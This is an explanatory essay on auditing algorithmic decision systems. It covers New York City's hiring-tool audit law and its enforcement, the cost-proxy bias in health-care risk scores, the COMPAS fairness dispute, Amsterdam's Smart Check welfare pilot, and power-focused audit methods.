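*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest study of the audits themselves. Gerchick works for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has criticised the law, but the team published its data and code so that others can check the results. The city keeps no central register, so the researchers spent hundreds of hours over 18 months searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of job as one audit. Eleven firms had conducted the audits. The researchers found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

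Three-quarters of the audit reports used historical data from real applicants. Another 16% used test data, which the rules allow when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result, and for 9% the researchers could not tell which kind was used. One audit generated its applicants' scores with a random-number function, which will usually produce similar rates for every group regardless of how the tool treats real applicants. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

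Historical data can mislead too, because the rules let an auditor pool records from many employers that use the same tool. A company may post an audit that contains little or none of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue. They call these "silent duplicates" and think pooling is a plausible cause, but the reports contain no explanation. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, add that the law does not specify the place or period the data should come from. Their company, Eticas, sells software for these audits. Based on the population figures in some published reports, they suspect that the data did not come from New York.

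A ratio calculated at the median can miss a larger disparity at the employer's actual cut-off. In the example above, the women's ratio was 0.88 when the auditor counted everyone in the upper half. Suppose the employer interviews only applicants who score above 85, and that 30 of the 200 men and 6 of the 100 women do so. The selection rates are then 0.15 and 0.06, and the women's ratio is 0.40. The law requires only the figure at the median. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities along the whole range of scores, since employers set very different cut-offs.

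The definition of an impact ratio also left room for disagreement. No ratio can exceed 1 if the auditor compares every group with the one that has the highest selection rate, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. Most of these came from a single firm, DCI Consulting Group, which combined data in a way that sometimes made another group the point of comparison.

Despite all this, many audits reported disparities, and 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or ethnicity, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-White group was selected at less than four-fifths of the rate for White applicants. The rest showed no clear pattern.

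Wright and colleagues' earlier finding that 96% of impact ratios were above 0.8 is compatible with the 53% figure, because theirs is a share of ratios and the 53% is a share of audits. One audit can contain 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio independently had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 23 ratios would have a 61% chance of containing at least one below 0.8 (1 − 0.96^23 ≈ 0.61). Wright and colleagues also report a raw count of nine low ratios out of 386, which is nearer 2% than 4% and would lower the chance to 42%. This is only a rough check, because ratios within an audit are not independent and the two studies cover different periods.

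One low ratio is weak evidence against a tool, because small groups can produce low ratios by chance. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants and a group has 20 members, there is about a 13% chance that it will select seven or fewer of them, which puts the group's ratio below four-fifths. Partly for this reason, the rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. As a result, audits often report nothing about Native Americans, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to remove the exclusion because it drops some of the people the law is meant to protect. A better answer might be to include these groups and report the uncertainty beside each ratio.

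### How much the missing applicants could change

Applicants often decline to give their race or sex, and the required calculations leave them out. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than had supplied it. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. For a group with *app* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *sel*, and with *x* applicants of unknown group, the true selection rate must satisfy:

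sel / (app + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (sel + x) / (app + x)

The group's selection rate is lowest if the applicants of unknown demographics all belong to the group and the tool rejected them all, and highest if it selected them all. Dividing each of these rates by the rate of the most selected group gives the range for the impact ratio.

In the earlier example, 45 of 100 women were selected and the top rate was 0.50, so the published ratio is 0.90. If there are also 30 applicants of unknown sex, the selection rate for women could be as low as 45 / 130 ≈ 0.35, for a ratio of 0.69, or as high as 75 / 130 ≈ 0.58, for a ratio of 1.15. The acceptable-looking published ratio is therefore compatible with a clear breach of the four-fifths rule, and also with women being selected at a higher rate than men.

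By this calculation, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the audits that disclosed how many applicants' groups were unknown. Gerchick and colleagues call their bounds "demonstrative" because the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The bounds also hold the other groups' rates fixed. The researchers chose these bounds because they require the fewest assumptions about who the unknown applicants are and are the easiest to explain.

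They also tried a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants divide among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, women are a third of the known applicants, so 10 of the 30 unknown applicants would be women. The women's ratio would then be between (45 / 110) / 0.50 ≈ 0.82 and (55 / 110) / 0.50 = 1.00, which is above 0.8 in either case. Under this assumption, the share of ratios that could be below 0.8 falls from 70% to 28%. The researchers suggest, based on earlier work on demographic data, that this assumption is also unrealistic, since people who withhold their race probably differ from those who give it.

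The bounds show that many of the published figures rule out very little. The 70% is therefore not an estimate of how many tools discriminate. It also includes very small groups, for which the ratio could take almost any value depending on a handful of applicants whose demographic group is unknown.

Employers could narrow the range without asking applicants for more information, because they already know which applicants of unknown group the tool selected. Suppose it selected 15 of the 30. In the worst case for women, the 15 it rejected were all women and the 15 it selected were all men. With the men's rate held at 0.50 as before, the women's ratio is then 45 / 115 / 0.50 ≈ 0.78. In the best case it is 60 / 115 / 0.50 ≈ 1.04. The law requires only a count of the people left out, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report results for them and use those results to tighten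 the bounds in this way.

Some companies have drawn firmer conclusions than such data support. One vendor wrote that its audit had made sure its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. BABL AI, the firm behind the criterion audit, reported that tools had "passed", including in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool. Clients whose tools fail may not publish their audits, so the lack of published failures may reflect which audits become public as much as how the firm judges tools.

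Auditors who spoke to Groves and colleagues described great difficulty in getting data from employers and vendors. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor usually holds the model and much of the data, and the law does not require the vendor to cooperate. Many of the auditors also saw the four-fifths rule as a flawed target that they had to address because clients worried about it. The law also does not clearly define what auditors must examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that an auditor could examine the tool alone or the whole hiring decision it is part of.

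### Enforcement: the State Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper describes the findings, and *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, covers them in more detail. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells audits under the law and produced the silent duplicates, so they have an interest in how strictly the city enforces it.

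The department relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. To test this process, the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department received very few real complaints and had not looked into why.

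The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies with published audits. The department had found one problem, but the staff found at least 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and where companies had posted the results. The department had an official workbook for such reviews and could have consulted the city's technology office, but had used neither. The potential violations have not been proven, and the check did not cover employers that had published nothing.

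The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because an agency that misses most complaints will not see much evidence. Job seekers also have little to complain about if an employer privately decides that the law does not apply and never tells them about the tool. In this respect, the law's drafting made enforcement harder. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller found that proactive enforcement was allowed but rare.

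The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to give clearer instructions for complaints, track them better, make more use of the technology office's experts, and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It also promised to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. These refusals matter more than the number of recommendations accepted, because a better complaints line will help the few applicants who know that a covered tool assessed them but won't reveal the employers that published nothing.

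The city council passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees. In an August note for employers, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still listed the Comptroller's report as a key development on Local Law 144. The note also describes amendments to Illinois's human rights law that took effect on 1 January 2026. They require notice when employers use AI and, unlike New York's audit law, prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions.

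Stricter enforcement would have addressed only part of the problem. The city could have made employers replace the audit based on random numbers, if it judged that the audit broke the rules, and caught employers that skipped a year. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so inspectors could not have used it to stop an employer from using a properly audited tool with a ratio of 0.5. They also could not have demanded a figure at the employer's real cut-off, because the law does not require one.

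### What the law achieved

Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination in hiring. Wright and colleagues doubt that anyone could find out under the present rules, because outsiders cannot tell who uses the tools, and employers may be withholding their worst results. Employers also often replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to follow a tool over time.

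The law made some employers examine the hiring tools they were using. Wright and colleagues think its most likely benefit is that employers have to pause, measure outcomes and discuss whether they need the tool at all. One company told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. This change might not make hiring fairer, because the human recruiters who take over may be more biased than the software, and no one has to audit them.

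The law also created paid work for auditors, who gained some practical knowledge of what a hiring audit needs. One auditor, Eticas, now recommends that regulators run a full technical check on a small random sample of audited systems, to discourage clients from supplying false data. Before the law, companies seldom had to show outsiders how their hiring tools treated different groups. There are now at least 116 sets of results, which Gerchick and colleagues have combined in one open dataset. The city and the state Comptroller reviewed 32 companies from lists that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled on their own initiative, so the state judged the city's work using evidence from outside auditors.

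## How a system can pass its audit and still do harm

New York's law lets an employer publish a bad audit result and keep using the system. A system whose results look good is a harder case for conformity auditing. Even with a competent auditor and a cooperative client, an audit can miss a serious harm that its criteria don't cover.

### The wrong objective: cost in place of need

American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find candidates. In the late 2010s, such tools scored roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). From a large academic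 hospital's records, they obtained the tool's inputs, its scores and the later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients.

The programme was for the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Cost was a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of health need. This seemed reasonable because sicker people usually receive more care and insurers already record what they spend. But Black patients at this hospital cost about $1,800 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty kept some patients from getting care even though they had insurance, and that discrimination and distrust of doctors also played a part.

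A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

Several ordinary audit tests would have missed this. The software did not use race as an input. Its cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. An impact ratio of the kind New York requires would have made the software appear to favor Black patients. They made up 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold but only about 12% of the sample, so the software selected them at roughly 1.6 times the rate for White patients. That was still too low given how ill they were. The Society of Actuaries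 had evaluated ten widely used tools, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

To estimate the size of the problem, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing the healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents this increase as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but it came from the simulation, not a retrained model. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the hospital's data, the Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% for a model that predicted cost and nearly twice as high, 26.7%, for one that predicted chronic illness.

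Human review did not make up for the proxy. Doctors could consider anyone with a score above the 55th percentile for the programme, and 19.2% of those who enrolled were Black. If the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health and cost. In tests, the new target cut the excess illness among Black patients with a given score by 84%. Someone first had to question the original target and have medical records to check it against, but the repair needed no new statistical technique.

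### The choice of measure: COMPAS

Even when everyone accepts the objective, an auditor has to choose a measure of fairness. The best-known dispute over that choice concerns COMPAS, a score that US courts used to judge how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and tracked who was arrested again within two years. Among those who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of White defendants.

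The vendor, Northpointe, replied that the score was equally predictive for Black and White people. About 60% of those it rated as higher risk in each group went on to reoffend. ProPublica had found the same thing, so the dispute was mostly about which numbers mattered.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both could be right. Four quantities describe the performance of such a score for any group:

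- The base rate, *p*, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- The positive predictive value, *PPV*, is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend. Northpointe relied on this measure.
- The false positive rate, *FPR*, is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the score rates high-risk. ProPublica's main complaint was about this one.
- The false negative rate, *FNR*, is the share of people who reoffend whom the score rates low-risk.

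They are tied together by an identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

An example with 1,000 people shows why. Suppose the base rate is 0.5, the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4. Of the 500 people who will reoffend, the score correctly rates 60%, or 300, as high-risk. Those 300 are 60% of everyone rated high-risk, so the score rates 500 people high-risk in total, 200 of them wrongly. The other 500 people in the group will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200/500 = 0.40.

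In a second group of 1,000 people, the base rate is 0.3 and the PPV and FNR are the same. The score identifies 180 of the 300 people who will reoffend. It rates 300 people high-risk in total, and the other 120 are among the 700 who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 120/700, or about 0.17. A person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second, even though the rating is equally reliable for both groups and misses the same share of reoffenders.

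If groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score with equal positive predictive values cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With equal positive predictive values and false negative rates, that difference alone would make the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the White one. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended (28%, against 48% for White defendants). Chouldechova also found a significant imbalance at the higher cut-off preferred by critics who thought ProPublica had set its cut-off for "higher risk" too low.

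The effect of the imbalance depends on how a court uses the score. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a person's sentence. With false positive rates of 0.40 and 0.17, people in the first group who would not have reoffended serve nearly three months more on average than their counterparts in the second. If a high-risk rating brings extra support instead, the same imbalance gives the first group more help. An auditor who has only the scores and the outcomes cannot tell which of these is happening.

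The data were also flawed. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had built its dataset incorrectly, giving a two-year reoffending rate of 45.1% instead of 36.2%. The error also distorted the PPVs, but it had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. A more serious problem is that both sides counted arrests or charges as reoffending. If police watch one group more closely, the arrest record becomes a proxy much like health-care cost. That group's measured base rate will be too high, and the identity will still hold for the distorted figures.

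### The boundary around the model

ProPublica and Northpointe both analysed the score, but judges made the decisions. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that researchers go wrong when they treat fairness as a property of software. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and to leave out its surroundings, a habit called abstraction. The paper names five traps that follow from this habit.

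The *framing trap* is a failure to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. Suppose a tool recommends detention before trial for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. Judges follow every recommendation for the first group but overrule a third of them for the second, so they detain 30 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 20 in the second. An auditor who examined only the tool would find equal recommendation rates and miss this disparity.

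The *portability trap* is the mistake of assuming that a tool that is fair in one setting will be fair in another. Selbst and colleagues point out that even two courts may differ too much for that assumption to hold. Employers run the same risk in New York's hiring audits when they rely on results pooled from other companies.

The *formalism trap* is the mistake of treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness. An auditor who checks only the four-fifths rule makes this mistake, because the rule is only a first step in US employment law and leaves out most of the legal question. An employer whose test fails the rule can still show that the test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The other side can then try to show that the employer refused an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative.

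The *ripple effect trap* is a failure to see how a tool changes the people and institutions around it. A judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as an intrusion, and that response may change once scores become routine. The tool may also change what the court values. A sentencing score measures dangerousness, but punishment has at least six other recognised purposes, including deterrence and rehabilitation. Judges may give less weight to the purposes that have no score.

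Lastly, the *solutionism trap* is the failure to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. A team that starts with a model and keeps adding context may improve the model without asking whether to build it.

Selbst and colleagues argue from examples and earlier research on technology in society, and they do not measure how often the traps occur. Their advice also sets no obvious limit on what to include, since almost anything could count as context. They accept that nobody can design for all of it and suggest including at least one social element, such as an institution, alongside the technical ones. At a minimum, an auditor might follow the system's output as far as the decision that affects somebody's life.

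### Careful preparation that failed in use: Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam avoided more of these mistakes than most public bodies do. In 2019 its welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model to select benefit applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it opened. It could also learn from the national government, which had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The resulting scandal, in which nearly 35,000 parents were wrongly accused, brought down the government in 2021. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, describes the project.

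The designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights, and consulted academics, its own data-protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte.

The city also wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to measure fairness by comparing the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for the original model on this measure and three others.

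| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group (the city's measure) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants did worse on the last, so the measures conflicted, as they did for COMPAS. The figures imply that city staff had marked about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in the data and 47% of the Dutch ones as worth investigating. Those judgements may have been biased.

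The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those with non-Western nationalities and more to those with Western ones, and did the reverse among everyone else. On the city's measure, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap on the last measure in the table grew, and so did full-time parents' disadvantage on the false positive rate. The city had not examined parenthood in its bias analysis.

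Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. In its Dutch Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it was better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the tool as out of use but still contains both claims.

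The people the model would score had objected long before. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. Its comments led the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, said that reweighting by nationality could leave a smaller group, such as migrant women, no better off.

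The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a 2023 pilot. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and that it was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

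The threshold was probably too low for real applications, because more than half of the cases in the training data had been marked as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of benefit recipients. The city could have raised it. Nobody has fully explained why the bias changed direction, though chance may account for some of the change. For example, if the model had wrongly flagged 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in six even if the model treated both groups identically. With a higher rate of wrong flags, chance would be a weaker explanation.

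The project's manager wanted to keep testing for about another year, but in November 2023 the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

The city's careful procedure arguably worked. The city tested the model under real conditions, watched for bias and effectiveness, and stopped when the results were poor. Without the pilot, it would probably have put the model into full use because of its good results in earlier tests. But the pilot did not address the objection that the Council had made 20 months before the project ended. That objection would have applied even to an accurate and unbiased model.

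### Harms with no single decision to test

In all these cases an auditor could, in principle, compare decisions with outcomes and count the errors, but some harms do not show up in any such count.

A system can pass its audit and still make mistakes that are much harder for some people to correct than for others. Suppose the housing-benefit tool from the earlier example wrongly sends equal shares of two groups to the investigators. People in the first group have a single employer and clear up the mistake with a payslip. People in the second do shift work for several employers and spend two weeks collecting records while the city withholds their payments. The error rates are equal, but each error places a far greater burden on the second group. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that auditors should count such burdens as part of a system's performance, because an agency can reduce its own administrative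 costs by passing work on to applicants.

Appeal statistics do not reliably measure this burden. In Rotterdam, where the city scored welfare recipients for fraud risk, Lighthouse Reports found that few of the people under investigation realised that an automated system had scored them. People cannot challenge a score they do not know about, so a small number of appeals may only mean that they were not told.

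The burden can also arise between organisations. *Data Patching* (Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on interviews with 41 people in Bangladesh who had struggled to use one institution's records at another. A certificate or medical report could be valid where it was issued and useless at the next office. People responded by paying gatekeepers, producing the same evidence again or piecing together scattered records. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, so separate audits could have cleared each of them. The study included only people who had had trouble, so it does not show how common the problem is, and it was not about AI in particular. But the same problem could easily arise when one agency's score becomes another agency's input.

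Chilling effects, in which people give up something they are entitled to because they fear attention or punishment, are even harder to detect. Suppose 1,000 people qualify for a benefit, and 50 of them decide not to apply after hearing that software will score them for fraud. Those 50 do not appear in the tool's data, and its error rates could even improve if the people who stay away have complicated records. The figures from Smart Check could not have shown whether this happened. To find out, someone would have to survey people who never applied, or compare applications before and after the tool's introduction with those in a similar city that did not use one.

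Concentration of power can do harm that no single audit would find. If recruiters at five employers each wrongly reject 20% of suitable applicants, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same suitable person is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five employers instead lease the same screening tool, set it up identically, and it also wrongly rejects 20%, all five reject the same one in five suitable applicants. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the contrast would be less extreme in practice. Still, each employer's audit would show the same error rate as before, because the harm comes from the vendor's position in the market. Dependence on a vendor is a related problem, since a city that cannot leave its supplier without losing access to its own data has little power to act on a bad audit.

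### What a better checklist could catch

Of these five gaps, the wrong objective is probably the easiest to close. A checklist could require the auditor to name what the system predicts and what that prediction stands for, and then to check the prediction against an independent measure of what it stands for. An auditor who compared scores with chronic illness would have found the problem with the health-care software. The test depends on having such a measure. Hospitals have medical records, but there is no comparable record of who committed a crime without being arrested.

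A checklist can also largely address failure in use. It can require a limited trial, a comparison with the process the system would replace, and a statement written beforehand of the results that would stop it. Amsterdam did much of this. Auditors would need to repeat the checks later, using methods for observing systems in use. Even then, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts warns in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened, so somebody will already have suffered it.

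A checklist could require auditors to publish the base rates and all the main error rates, which would stop a vendor from showing only the favorable ones, but it cannot settle which measure to use. Someone still has to decide whether equal reliability matters more than equal false positives, and that depends on how being flagged affects a person.

A longer checklist would help with some of the abstraction traps. It could require the auditor to measure the final human decision and use local data. It could also cover whether the system should exist, as some frameworks already do. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes a "go-or-no-go decision" for organisations on whether an AI system is appropriate. This check is weak because the organisation that wants the system usually makes the decision.

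A checklist could cover only some of the harms in the last group. For appeals, it could require figures on how long corrections take and how much they burden the people affected. But a checklist applied to one system, with its operator's records as the evidence, would not reveal people who never applied or a vendor's hold over a whole market. Ragnedda and Ruiu propose a "power test" that would go further by examining who set the objective and who can contest it.

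Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an AI system's objective is already a policy choice and that an audit can at least make it visible. They are answering the usual objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to elected officials, and they agree that auditors should not make policy. In Amsterdam, the choice was visible and the people affected had rejected it. A rule requiring consultation would have changed nothing, because the city had consulted the Participation Council, which was only advisory, and was free to start the pilot anyway.

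## Auditing who holds power over a system

Amsterdam's Participation Council could object to Smart Check but had no power to stop it. An auditor would have had to examine how the city made decisions to learn this, because the model's code and error rates would not have shown it.

Such an audit needs different evidence, so the auditor reads contracts, budgets and minutes, and interviews the people who commissioned the system as well as those who built it. The findings go to a council or board, rather than to the engineers who would correct an error rate, because only a council or board can rewrite a contract or drop an objective. When Birhane and colleagues sorted academic audits by type, they had to add a category for "ecosystem" audits, which examine the communities and surroundings that a system affects or depends on. In one of these, researchers held workshops on child-welfare algorithms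 with front-line workers and families.

### Studying up

The anthropologist Laura Nader urged her colleagues to "study up", meaning to examine elites, whom they had largely neglected. *Studying Up* (Barabas, Doyle and colleagues, 2020) applied her idea to pretrial risk assessment tools in the United States. These tools typically estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date if released before trial. Researchers had mostly debated whether the scores were fair to defendants, but Barabas and colleagues proposed studying the people who hold authority in the courts.

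*The Judicial Risk Assessment Development Process* describes how university researchers tried this with bail. In the jurisdiction they studied, a judge had to set bail within 24 hours of an arrest and review the decision if the defendant was still in jail 24 hours later. The researchers therefore treated any detention of more than 48 hours as a sign that a judge had set unaffordable bail without due process. They called this a "failure to adhere" to the Constitution, a play on the "failure to appear" that ordinary risk assessment tools predict. Courts collect personal details about defendants but not about judges, so the team searched the web for the judges' ages, marital status and education. They then trained a model to predict which bail decisions would lead to a failure to adhere.

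The model had an ROC AUC of 79%, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failure above a randomly chosen non-failure. The researchers compared this with 66.4% for the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used tool for scoring defendants. The comparison means little, because the two models predict different events. The 48-hour limit is also a proxy, since a judge might have properly considered a defendant's means and still detained them for longer. But defendants face the same weaknesses when a court scores them, which makes the exercise a good demonstration.

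The researchers had first obtained the court records for a study of trends in bail decisions. The state paused that study because it thought using its own data to ask questions about judges was too politically risky. The researchers later reused the data for their model. An auditor who studies up should expect this kind of resistance, since the people being studied often control the records.

Interviews can reveal what such records don't. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts about how they used risk scores in pretrial hearings. Esthappan found that the judges invoked the scores selectively, to make punitive decisions look legitimate. Judges could use a perfectly calibrated score this way too, so an auditor who tested only its accuracy would miss the problem.

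### From bias to power

In a 2020 article in *Nature*, the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri argued that people should ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. An auditor can make this question concrete by listing who could do what before a system was introduced and who can do it now. For instance, before a city adopts a tool that ranks benefit claims, a caseworker may choose which claims to investigate and explain the choice to a manager. Afterwards, the vendor's model may largely determine which claims are investigated, and the caseworker may be unable to explain why.

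In *Studying Up Machine Learning Data*, Miceli, Posada and Yang (2021) take up Kalluri's question and argue that talk of "bias" often hides it. Their opening example is Facebook's "real name" policy. In 2015 Facebook's software failed to recognise the names of hundreds of Indigenous North American users as real, and the company cancelled their accounts. Someone looking for bias would conclude that the training data contained too few Indigenous names and add more. Miceli and colleagues would also ask who decides what a real name is, and whether Facebook needs the policy at all.

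Researchers often treat the personal opinions of workers who label training data as a source of error and try to correct for them. But managers and clients decide what counts as a correct label. The labellers whom Miceli and colleagues interviewed in Argentina earned about $1.80 an hour, and workers on labelling platforms risk a ban if they ignore instructions. An auditor who suspects a labelling problem should therefore measure how often labellers disagree, ask for the written instructions, and find out who approved them.

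The paper by Miceli and colleagues is a commentary, and its examples do not fully support its broadest claim, that machine learning will inevitably perpetuate injustice while powerful organisations with their own agendas control it. The manufacturer of the health-care software that used cost in place of need was such an organisation, yet it worked with its critics to remove most of the bias they had measured. The paper's narrower claim is better supported. It says that a search for bias cannot show that a system's purpose is wrong, because the search takes that purpose as given.

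### The power test

Ragnedda and Ruiu's "power test" turns these ideas into four questions that an auditor can ask an organisation. They want regulators to build the test into existing assessments and purchasing reviews, mainly for systems that affect work, education, health, welfare, credit, migration, policing or access to public services. They list much of the evidence an auditor should look for. They do not define a failing answer, but an auditor can usually infer one from the purpose of the question.

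The auditor first asks who defined the problem. The business case, the minutes of the meeting that approved it and the vendor's specification should show who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation. These documents should also state any proxy the system uses and why it represents the real goal. The auditor can then interview whoever signed the approval. The answer is inadequate if nobody can name that person, or if the organisation accepted the vendor's standard target because the data happened to be available.

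The auditor next examines who controls the system, including its data, model, computing infrastructure and intellectual property. The main evidence is the contract. Ragnedda and Ruiu say that a public body's contract should guarantee access to documentation, records of changes, incident reports and independent testing. It should also let the body change supplier or shut the system down without losing essential data or services. The auditor can check this by asking staff to export their records or process a day's cases without the tool. A vendor can own the model without this being a problem, unless the public body needs the vendor's permission to find out whether the model works.

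To learn who benefits from a system and who is harmed by its errors, the auditor needs the budget, the error rates for each group, and figures on delays and appeals. Caseworkers and applicants can describe burdens that nobody recorded, such as days spent collecting documents. An organisation's answer is inadequate if it has calculated its own savings precisely but never investigated how the system burdens the people it assesses.

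Finally, the auditor asks who can contest a decision. Affected people should be able to get the relevant information, challenge the data, reach a person responsible for the decision, and obtain a remedy in time for it to matter. The auditor can start with the notices and the complaints log, but following several complaints from beginning to end provides better evidence. The process is inadequate if the person who handles complaints has no power to change the result. Ragnedda and Ruiu also want affected communities to have a say in the system's objective before deployment.

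### Two audits of the same benefits tool

The hypothetical housing-benefit tool, which picks 2,000 claims a year for investigation, shows how the two kinds of audit differ. Suppose one auditor checks it against the city's three rules on risk assessment, human override and yearly selection figures, and another asks the four questions.

| Question | What the checklist auditor finds | What the power-test auditor finds |
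|---|---|---|
| Who defined the problem? | The city completed its risk assessment before launch. Pass. | The finance department chose to look for overpayments. Nobody considered underpayments, or simply reminding claimants to report changes in income. |
| Who controls the tool? | A named official can overrule it, and all 25 sampled files contain a signed review. Pass. | The official can overrule a ranking but cannot switch the tool off. The vendor can update the model without notice, and the contract forbids independent testing. |
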